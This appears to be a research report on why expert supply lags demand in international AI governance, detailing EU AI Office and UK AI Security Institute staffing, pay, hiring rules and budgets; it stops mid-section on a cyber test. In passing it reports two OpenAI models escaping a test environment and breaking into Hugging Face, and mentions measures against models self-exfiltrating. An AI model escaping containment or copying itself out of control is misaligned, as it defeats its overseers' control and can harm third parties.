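# Why the Supply of Experts in International AI Governance May Lag Behind Demand

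## What the work requires and how a shortage can be recognised

International AI governance consists of the rules, institutions, agreements and technical checks that shape artificial intelligence across borders. It includes United Nations talks and national bodies whose work affects other countries, such as the British government institute that tests American models. It also includes the European Union's AI Act, which binds foreign companies that sell in Europe. Most of this is recent. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) cites a count by Stanford's AI Index of one AI-related law in 2016 and 28 in 2023, across 128 countries. The British institute opened in 2023 and the EU's AI Office in 2024.

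These bodies and the AI companies want people who understand both advanced AI and public policy, and many in the field think there are too few. According to *Technical governance*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that steers people towards work it considers valuable, there are "far more roles open than people qualified to fill them". The guide doesn't give the number of open roles or qualified people. Whether the claim is right depends on what the work is, how long people take to learn it, and whether employers have jobs to offer.

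### Who does the work

The European Commission's recruitment notice *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes jobs in the office that implements the AI Act and supervises general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and that developers build into many products. Technology specialists design and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. They also work with national authorities to investigate suspected breaches, follow the market, and deal with companies and with governments outside the EU. Legal officers take part in the investigations and contribute to guidelines, codes of practice and standards. Operations specialists track each company's dealings with the office and flag missed deadlines, and paralegals keep the case files.

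Elsewhere these tasks fall to separate organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, until 2025 the AI Safety Institute) is a research body inside a government department. It tests frontier models (the most capable ones available at a given time), including several before their release. A centre in the US Commerce Department evaluates frontier models for risks to national security. Committees at standards bodies turn legal duties into requirements that an engineer can check, while diplomats and UN officials negotiate agreements between countries. The AI companies, or labs, employ governance staff who advise on safety policy and on what to release. Independent evaluators such as METR test the labs' models from outside, and think tanks supply many of the proposals that the other organisations debate.

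Even the legal drafting requires technical knowledge. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and somebody has to decide what is adequate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study of the Act, reports that the accompanying Code of Practice spells this out as access controls, encryption, protection against insiders, simulated attacks, and measures to stop a model from copying itself out of its developer's control. That list would be hard to draft without both an engineer's knowledge of security and a lawyer's knowledge of how much the Act can support.

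### Skills and eligibility

The AI Office does not expect one person to have all these skills, and plans to have technology specialists and lawyers work on cases together. Its notice lists ten sub-profiles for technology specialists, including chips and data centres, the security of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), auditing, forecasting, and the risk that AI helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It asks separately for lawyers with at least two or three years' experience in fields such as EU digital, competition or product-safety law.

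A mixed team works only if its members can understand one another. Experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted called being a "bridge" between technical and policy conversations one of the most useful skills in this career, and *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI's careers page, lists "bridge-builders" among the people who do well there. The bar for bridging may be lower than outsiders assume. The same 80,000 Hours guide reports that a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington. This seems somewhat at odds with its claim of severe scarcity, since universities produce a great many computer science graduates, but "AI governance expert" probably covers several labour markets. Training someone to explain a machine learning paper to a legislator's staff is fairly quick. It takes longer to train someone who can invent a new test for a dangerous capability and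 defend the result against the lab that built the model.

Eligibility rules further reduce the number of people each employer can hire. The AI Office notice is open only to EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second, and the jobs are in Brussels. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor visas, but its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some of its posts need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, or ten at the highest level. Most US federal roles require citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or travel there regularly, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*.

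The AI Office and most US agencies cannot hire a Brazilian engineer in São Paulo who has the right skills but no second passport. AISI can hire this engineer for a technical post, but probably not for one that needs vetting until some years after the engineer moves. The world could therefore have enough experts in total while every one of these employers runs short.

### Why supply may lag

Supply may lag because demand can grow faster. Demand for governance staff can jump in a day, when a law passes or an incident alarms a government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, required several federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers. Supply comes through a talent pipeline, the sequence of training, first jobs, promotion and retention that turns newcomers into experts an employer can use, and each stage takes time. Labour economists have seen this pattern in other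 professions. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) gives the example of physicians, whose training takes so many years that supply cannot rise quickly even after everyone has noticed the demand.

In June 2024, weeks after the EU approved the AI Act, Reuel and colleagues made an early and influential case that AI governance requires technical knowledge at every stage. In their account, officials have to understand AI systems well enough to set priorities, then turn those priorities into verifiable requirements, and then enforce them. The need is most obvious in enforcement, because a regulator who does not know how developers work can neither spot a violation nor challenge a company's account of itself. Hiring private auditors does not remove the problem, since they were also scarce in 2024.

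The paper is now dated, and its evidence was thin even when it was published. It reports finding "little empirical evidence" on how prepared governments were. Its most striking figure is that under 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while more than 65% went into the private sector. That figure comes from a 2017 source, which predates all the testing and supervisory bodies described above. It also shows only where graduates went, which depends on what governments were offering them as well as on how many graduates there were.

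AI changes while people are studying it, a complication that medicine mostly lacks. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from a Washington think tank, compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take a person five minutes on average. GPT-5, released two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take two hours and 17 minutes. A student who began a two-year master's degree when GPT-4 came out would have only recently graduated when GPT-5 arrived. Longer tasks also call for different tests, so evaluators need to relearn part of what they learned on chatbots. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that safeguards that catch a single harmful request are much less effective against AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, when the harm builds up over many innocent-looking steps.

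Still, supply does not have to lag behind demand. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the Council approved it in 2024, so anyone planning a supervisory staff had three years' warning that some kind of law was coming. Expertise can also develop before policymakers ask for it. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* recounts how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University began work on AI policy in 2019, when few policymakers cared. CSET needed funding to employ researchers while demand was low, but they were ready to testify to Congress on controlling chip exports when interest rose. Its founding director went on to advise the president.

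Turnover can matter as much as training. Suppose an office with 100 staff suddenly needs 200. Each year it loses 15% of its existing staff and can recruit and absorb 40 newcomers. It has 125 people after one year, then 146, 164, 180, 193 and finally 204. It passes its target only in the sixth year, after hiring 240 people for a net gain of 104.

If 5% leave each year instead, the same office reaches 200 in about three years, after hiring 120 people. An office that loses 15% a year and can take on only 25 newcomers a year never reaches 200, because at about 167 staff departures equal arrivals and it stops growing. Experience matters as well as headcount. In year six of the first case, 40 of the 204 staff are in their first year, and if the work needs 200 people with at least a year's experience in the office, reaching that number takes twelve years. These figures are hypothetical, but they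 show how an office could stay short of staff for years even with no shortage of applicants.

### Hard hiring and real shortages

Economists use the word "shortage" more narrowly than employers, who usually apply it whenever they cannot fill their posts. Barnow and colleagues define a shortage as a sustained period in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions. The best evidence is a rise in the number of vacancies and in how long they last. Other signs are that pay rises relative to similar occupations and that employers advertise more widely, lower their requirements or train people themselves. Barnow and colleagues looked for such signs in four American occupations with a reputation for shortages, including pharmacists and special education teachers, and found no shortage at the time in any of them, perhaps largely because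 of the recession.

These tests work badly for governance jobs. Where a civil service pay scale fixes salaries, pay may not rise even when employers badly need staff, so flat pay is weak evidence against a shortage. Vacancies can also understate the need, because a ministry without money for AI staff advertises no posts, even if the public would be better off with fifty specialists there. Barnow and colleagues call this a "social demand shortage", a term they borrow from the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron for a market that clears but leaves society with fewer workers than it would like. Many claims about AI governance talent seem to be judgements of this kind, about how many experts the world ought to employ. They may well be correct, but vacancy figures are not enough to show whether they are.

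The best-known sceptical analysis, published by CSET in 2021, examined American employment and wages between 2015 and 2019 and found a probable gap for computer and information research scientists, whose training is long. The education system was keeping up with demand for software developers and data scientists, and there was no notable gap for project managers or user experience designers. *The reality of America's AI talent shortages*, written by Diana Gehlhaus of CSET for The Hill, distinguishes more broadly between a general lack of people with a skill and a shortage at one organisation or place caused by below-market pay, poor hiring, little advancement or demands for an odd mix of experience. More training helps with the first problem but may do nothing for the second.

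Tech Brew's *The perceived AI "talent gap" may not be so big or urgent* (2021) covered the findings. In the version CSET reposted, the MIT economist David Autor contrasted AI with surgery and nuclear engineering, where supply lags demand by five to ten years. Autor thought most AI tools do not take years to learn. The data are old and concern people who build AI, so they do not show whether governments have enough evaluators today. The reasoning is less dated, and it suggests looking for long shortages mainly among research-grade evaluators and people with years of regulatory experience.

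Better data on the AI workforce would help governments recognise a shortage, but they mostly lack it. Siddhi Pal, who leads work on the AI workforce at the European think tank Interface, argued in Diplomatic Courier in April 2026 that governments are making decisions about a labour market "they cannot see". National employment surveys do not track where AI specialists train, where they move or why they leave, and most existing datasets lump different roles together. Interface built its own dataset in response. *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* (Pal, Schneider and Nurski, 2025) sorts skills into three tiers, from basic AI literacy through software and data skills to advanced research and engineering.

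Estimates of the AI workforce depend heavily on definitions. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States develop AI systems, while CSET's previous definition, which counted whole occupations, would have given nearly 28 million. Neither these figures nor the Interface tiers show how many people could staff an AI regulator. One of the rules used to train CSET's classifier marks a job titled "attorney" as unrelated to AI development. This is sensible for identifying developers, but it excludes the legal officers whom the AI Office wants. The Interface tiers grade technical skill and leave out law, diplomacy and regulatory experience.

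### Five constraints and four harms

Without a census, the practical approach is to ask why a particular employer is short of experts. Five constraints cover most of the possible causes, and each produces different evidence.

| Constraint | What an observer would see | What would ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few qualified people | Posts stay open even where pay is competitive and hiring is quick | Training, or wider eligibility |
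| Uncompetitive pay or slow hiring rules | Suitable people apply, then withdraw or decline | Higher pay, faster procedures |
| Too few funded posts | Qualified applicants far outnumber jobs | A larger budget |
| A weak or unstable mandate | Hiring stops or staff leave when politics shifts | Secure legal powers |
| Too few senior staff to supervise newcomers | Junior applicants are plentiful and senior posts stay empty | Retention, experienced recruits |

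Employers often want to hire before they have funded posts, meaning jobs they have both the authority and the money to fill. The AI Office's notice estimates about 40 openings in 2027, subject to a budget still under negotiation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, cites a finding that uncompetitive salaries prevent US agencies from recruiting and keeping AI specialists. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* criticises the American testing centre's lack of a statutory basis and adequate funding. A shortage of supervisors also limits hiring, and outsiders notice this constraint least. Many researchers need mentors early in their careers, according to 80,000 Hours, so an office with two senior evaluators cannot usefully take on thirty graduates.

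The constraints are also easy to mistake for one another. Low pay looks like a lack of candidates to a manager who sees only the applicants. An unstable mandate drives out senior staff, and their absence limits how many juniors the office can train. Spending on training achieves little if graduates find no funded posts, as does creating posts when nobody eligible can do the work.

A shortage of experts can cause harm in four ways. The simplest is delay, as when an understaffed office issues guidance late or tests a model only after its release.

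The second sign of a shortage is technical error. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips above a performance threshold. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one specification lowered to fall below the threshold. 80,000 Hours attributes this to poor technical drafting, which may be partly right, though companies can try to design around any fixed threshold. Reuel and colleagues give a more serious example from aviation. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, wrongly classed it as low-risk, and so did not examine it more closely before the crashes that grounded the aircraft. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed.

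The third harm is dependence on the companies that governments are trying to regulate. Egan and colleagues emphasise that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of firms. A government without its own experts has to rely on those firms for much of what it knows. *Law Proofing the Future* draws on research into regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its regulator, to warn that such advice is mixed with self-interest. Standards bodies face the same risk because they rely mainly on contributors from industry. This reliance does little damage when everyone wants devices to work together, but it matters much more when the standard determines what a developer must spend on safety.

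The fourth is unequal voice between countries. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), drawing on recent work on AI capacity, notes that a government cannot shape the norms under negotiation if it has no seat at the talks or lacks the technical staff to make use of one. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), on the countries outside the rich West, recommends policy research centres at local universities, fellowships and home-grown think tanks, since ordinary training courses are not enough. These measures would supply the staff, but a country with excellent negotiators can still be left out when a few governments hold the important talks among themselves.

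## How the European Union staffs its AI Office

The EU's AI Office has unusually strong legal powers, and the rules for joining it are public. Since 2 August 2026, its staff have been able to demand documents and model access from providers of general-purpose AI, run their own evaluations and order corrective measures. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Every provider must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

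The office has duties beyond enforcement, and some of its six units promote robotics, innovation and socially useful AI. In autumn 2025, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, put the office's responsibilities at well over 100. The list has since grown. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers. It made the office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, while national authorities are responsible for most other systems.

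### Headcount

The Commission planned for the office to have more than 140 staff from its first day in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Transformer reported that in autumn 2025 the office had just over 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. It was still short of that in June 2026, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, put the total at more than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

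*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a more exact count from a Commission official at the end of July. The office then had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the safety unit. Those two units do most of the work on general-purpose models, so the relevant number for enforcement is about 72. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026) gives 71. The figures of 35 or 36 in some press coverage probably describe only one of the units. The safety unit may have shrunk between June and July, or the counts for those months may have defined it differently.

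Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people. They have a little over a third of that. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the think tank Pour Demain set a lower target of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Both numbers are judgements about how much supervision Europe ought to have, so the office could fill every post in its budget and still fall far short of either.

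### From application to contract

The Commission's July 2026 call sets out how specialists can join the enforcement team. Applicants choose one of four profiles (technology, legal, operations or paralegal). They must meet the citizenship and language rules and have fulfilled any military service obligations. Lawyers need hands-on experience of compliance checks, audits or investigations, which they may have gained at a public authority or by advising companies. Paralegals need a relevant diploma and two years' experience. The call sets no minimum years of experience for technology specialists, so a capable recent graduate can apply.

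Applicants then fill in a form for the AI Office, due in this round by 8 September 2026, and separately join the contract-staff database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office. The AI Office stores the forms, and recruiters search them each time a post becomes vacant. They may invite the best matches to sit EPSO's computer-based multiple-choice tests, attend an interview, or both. Candidates must pass the tests before the Commission can hire them, but passing does not entitle them to a job.

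Successful candidates start on a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a total of up to six years. The Commission's conflict-of-interest rules could cause difficulties for people who come from AI companies or hold shares in them.

An engineer with another offer is therefore choosing between a definite job and a place in a database. Even a successful applicant has to move to Brussels on a contract that guarantees only a year. Some people will accept these terms because the work is important or EU experience is valuable later, but they probably deter people with families or permanent jobs.

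The six-year limit creates turnover that higher pay would not prevent. If 40 people join in 2027 and stay as long as they can, the office will lose all of them in 2033 except any who win another kind of EU post. An office that employed everyone on such contracts, with start dates spread evenly, would lose about 17% of its staff each year even if nobody resigned. This is slightly above the loss rate of the hypothetical office that took six years to double its staff. The AI Office also has permanent officials, so its rate should be lower.

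### Pay, waiting and the European pool

Job advertisements in 2025 listed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that this would be good pay in almost any other sector but that the salaries "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. András Baneth, a consultant who studies EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to improve an offer.

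Hiring also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk, head of EU policy at the Future of Life Institute. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants stricter enforcement, and helps fund Transformer's publisher. Uuk did not say how many candidates withdrew, but the claim fits what else is known about the process and is the most direct evidence that the office lost suitable, interested candidates.

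Nationality slowed hiring further. Recruits legally had to be EU citizens, and recruiters were also under pressure to balance all 27 EU nationalities. Baneth doubted that any written rule requires this balance and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. A manager who already has several good German candidates might therefore keep looking for other nationalities, even though the work does not depend on which EU country a person comes from.

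It is harder to say how many Europeans could do the work. Interface's Siddhi Pal told Transformer in 2025 that the pool of AI specialists with European nationality was "very small", and that many of the best had left for the United States or preferred cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) is more encouraging. It uses public professional profiles from September 2025 and counts more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers in Germany alone, with just over 3,000 in Munich and 2,850 in Berlin. It also finds more AI specialists moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in years.

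Forty posts equal about 0.2% of Germany's AI workforce of 17,000, though some of those workers cannot apply. Only half took their first degree in Germany, and although many of the others come from elsewhere in the EU, a growing share trained in India. Most of the 17,000 have probably never tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The shortage is therefore likely to be of people with narrow specialisms, such as evaluating a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and of people willing to live in Brussels, rather than of European AI engineers in general.

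The office has attracted good people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AI Security Institute. But in 2025 at least two of the office's staff left for the British institute, which was growing faster and had looser nationality rules for technical staff.

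### Two senior vacancies

The Commission has now filled both of the senior AI Office posts that were empty in autumn 2025, head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser. Both were vacant when the office opened in June 2024, although the Commission hoped to announce names from that summer (Agence Europe, *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office*, 2024). The safety unit went 18 months without a head before the appointment of Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades' experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025).

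The Commission took more than two years to find the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. It first looked among its own staff, MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argued against this in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They thought the EU institutions were very unlikely to have a suitable scientist already, and warned that the office would struggle to recruit technical staff without a well-qualified adviser.

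The Commission then advertised the post, with applications closing in December 2024. Euronews (2025) reported the following May that dozens of people had applied but no one had been appointed. In August 2026, about 20 months after the deadline, the Commission confirmed that it had selected Alessandro Abate. Abate is a professor at Oxford who works on methods for proving that automated systems behave as intended, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

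The dozens of applications make it hard to blame the whole delay on scarcity, though they do not prove that any applicant was suitable. Petropoulos and Reddel's warning was also too pessimistic in one respect, since Brauner, Möller and Grosse-Holz all joined while both senior posts were vacant. Any harm the vacancies did to the office is harder to observe, but for a year and a half the safety unit had no permanent head to set priorities and train newcomers.

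### Enforcement before reinforcements

The EU had known for two years from the Act's timetable that enforcement would start on 2 August 2026. The call for extra enforcement staff closed five weeks after that date, and the Commission expects the roughly 40 jobs to become available during 2027. The first recruits could therefore arrive five months after the powers took effect, and the last about 16 months after.

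If the 40 people arrive at an even pace, they will have done about 20 person-years of work by the end of 2027, compared with about 57 if they had all started on 2 August 2026. The difference in useful work is probably larger, because newcomers also have to learn the office's procedures.

The plan also requires the office to hire faster than it has so far. Its staff grew by about 20 in the ten months to July 2026. Adding 40 people in a year would mean growing about two-thirds faster, and the office will also have to replace anyone who leaves.

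Press reports have sometimes overstated how close the office is to getting its extra staff. Fortune (2026) wrote at the end of July that the EU "is now expanding" the office by 38 people. These are probably the same jobs as the roughly 40 in the call, which Soares more accurately describes as a proposal that depended on the 2027 budget. That budget is now law. Negotiators agreed it on 11 November 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026), and Parliament gave its final approval later that month. The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026) reports that total spending is €300 million above the Commission's original proposal. The increase is encouraging for the office but does not guarantee these posts.

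If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units would have about 112 people, still well short of Voss's 200 and Pour Demain's 160.

### The Commission's defence

Virkkunen defended the office's capacity in a written reply to the Polish MEP Piotr Müller in June 2026. Müller had asked whether the EU had the technical ability to enforce its rules, after revelations about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Virkkunen replied that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency was also helping. From August, companies would also have to answer the office's requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models.

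This is a reasonable reply to the concern that the office is staffed by generalists, but whether the unit is big enough depends partly on how the office uses its people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wants active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The 38 safety staff would amount to about six people per developer if they covered six developers, but fewer than two per company if they covered all 27 companies that had signed the AI Act's Code of Practice by September 2025.

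The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026. Its members can alert the office to systemic risks and advise on how to evaluate models. Using a panel partly avoids the citizenship rule that limits ordinary hiring. The Commission lists 13 of the 60 members under countries outside the EU, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the American policy researcher Miles Brundage. Abate is also on the panel. In October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models.

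Panel members serve for two years at a time, and most have academic jobs. They can tell the office's staff what to look for or whether a test is sound. They probably could not do the daily work of an investigation, such as reading a company's documents, following up on unanswered questions and building a case that would withstand a court challenge.

### What limits the office

Pay and hiring rules seem to have limited the office's staffing more than anything else until the end of 2025. The office intended to hire 35 people that autumn, so it presumably had posts for them, yet seven months after its deadline it was still about 15 short of the expected total. Departures may explain some of the gap. But the lost candidates, the long search for an adviser and the continuing attraction of better-paid work at the AI labs also suggest that pay and hiring rules were the main constraint.

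From 2027, the number of funded posts matters more. Meeting Voss's figure would take about 128 more people in the two units, but the Commission asked for 38. Faster recruitment cannot fill the other 90 posts, because those posts do not exist. The budget was also tight from the start. Transformer puts it at €46.5 million, less than half of what the British institute began with.

The shortage of qualified people is a real but narrower constraint. It affects the rarest specialisms most, and the citizenship rule makes it worse. The lack of senior staff was serious through 2025 and has since eased, but it could return when six-year contracts start to expire.

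The AI Office's legal mandate is secure, and lawmakers recently extended it, but political support is less certain. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that worries about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to regulate more heavily. The US government is also hostile. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. There is no sign so far that this political pressure has driven staff away, but it could affect how many posts governments will fund.

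The evidence that the AI Office has a staffing gap is stronger than the evidence that the gap has caused harm. Critics complain about the office's speed and size, but they have not identified a technical error that more staff would have prevented. The office recruits from all 27 member states, so unequal influence among them is hardly an issue, though some of its decisions affect people outside the EU.

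The office's dependence on companies is easier to find. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. But a bigger staff would not have changed the legal limits on the office. Its power to demand information began only in August, and The New York Times found that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which put the incident in a legal grey area.

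Delay is the best-supported harm from understaffing, but the evidence is mixed. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code of Practice. Applications for the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents business and civil society, closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the members until June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Understaffing may have contributed to both delays, though disagreement over a contested text or slow paperwork could explain them just as well. The New York Times, drawing on more than 20 interviews, concluded that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. However, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests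 for information*. The strain on the 72 staff will be greater once they have to check the answers and test the models behind them.

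## How the United Kingdom recruited for its AI Security Institute

The EU gave its AI Office legal powers before recruiting staff to use them, whereas Britain recruited first and still hasn't given AISI's staff legal power over AI companies. AISI grew out of a £100 million taskforce set up in 2023. That year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. Sunak announced the institute in November 2023, and by August 2025 it had about 250 staff, including about 90 technical staff, according to Transformer. The AI Office, which opened seven months after AISI, had about half as many people.

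### Staff and money

More recent counts cover only technical staff. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, put their number at "over a hundred" in October 2026, and the AI Security Institute's website gives a similar figure. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, gives AISI's total staff as roughly 100. This is probably the number of technical staff mislabelled as the total, since AISI is unlikely to have lost 150 people in nine months.

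Growing from 90 technical staff to just over 100 in 14 months would be slow for an organisation that describes itself as "scaling quickly", but "over a hundred" could also mean 140.

A lack of money does not seem to be the reason. By May 2026 the government had committed £360 million to AISI, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million for the year. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for an unspecified period. If AISI paid all 250 people the top technical salary of £145,000, salaries and pension contributions would come to about £42 million a year, and the new money alone would cover them for almost three years. Much of it will presumably go on computing, but AISI could probably afford to pay its specialists more if the government allowed it.

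### Hiring without an open competition

British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, and a regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces the rule. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them or when they allow someone to take part in a government employment scheme. Departments use these exceptions to bring in scarce skills for a fixed period.

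AISI went to the Civil Service Commission in 2024 because slow hiring put it at a disadvantage in the job market. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says that the people AISI wanted normally go from application to starting work in one week. That sounds optimistic even for AI companies, but they certainly hire faster than the AI Office, which took several months.

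AISI's parent department first argued in a business case that the team had to start work urgently and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission then piloted Class Approvals, which cover a type of appointment in advance. Each approval specified which kinds of role AISI could fill and how it had to assess candidates, including technical and behavioural interviews. Within those limits, AISI could appoint a small number of people without an open competition.

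AISI had to report on how it used the approvals, and the Commission monitored whether it kept to the conditions. Once satisfied, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions the department could make. It has since offered Class Approvals to other organisations. The Commission also publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2 or above, roughly director level.

Candidates still face a demanding selection process. In *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement that closed on 30 September 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for researchers and engineers to attack the safeguards of AI models. The process has up to six stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a conversation with senior leaders. The public advertisement shows that AISI does not recruit only by privately approaching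 people it already knows.

### A salary in two parts

The same advertisement shows how AISI pays more than the civil service usually can. Each salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance". The employer also contributes 28.97% of the base to a pension.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
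| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

An engineer in the middle of Level 5, for example, receives a base of £61,620 and an allowance of £48,380. The total salary of £110,000 is nearly 80% more than the base alone. The allowance is ordinary pay, and its one drawback is that the employer's pension contribution is calculated only on the base. If the contribution applied to the whole £110,000, it would be about £14,000 a year higher.

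Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so a promotion from one to the other changes only the allowance. This suggests that AISI can keep the base salary within a civil service grade and use the allowance to respond to the market. The job also falls outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists.

The top salary is worth about $195,000, roughly 60% more than the highest pay in the AI Office's 2025 advertisements, although low taxes on EU staff narrow the gap. It is still far below what the AI labs pay. The Star reports that many AISI staff gave up pay packages worth millions, and that some call their time in government a "tour of duty". The allowance makes the pay cut easier to accept for people who already want to do the work, but it probably attracts few others.

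### Nationality and vetting

AISI can hire technical staff from almost anywhere, which has allowed it to recruit people such as Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads its red team. Davies joined after Harvard rather than taking a job in San Francisco. Non-technical staff need Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status or another qualifying status, according to AISI's careers page.

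Security vetting makes the technical rules stricter than they look. Successful applicants for Davies's team need a criminal record check and the baseline clearance for government staff. AISI also has a "strong preference" for people who could pass a Counter Terrorism Check. That check and the next level, Security Clearance, usually require two years of residence, while Developed Vetting, the highest level, usually requires ten.

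An engineer who moved from Toronto to London in October 2026 would therefore usually have to wait until October 2028 for either of the first two, and until 2036 for the third. Not every AISI job requires vetting, so the engineer could test models in the meantime, but not in a post that depends on secret intelligence. AISI works closely with the national security agencies, so this restriction could matter more as its work becomes more sensitive.

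### What the staff can do

AISI's test of three OpenAI models in late 2026 shows what a government gets from a team like this. AISI staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to attack. They worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak point, as Constantin (2026) explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

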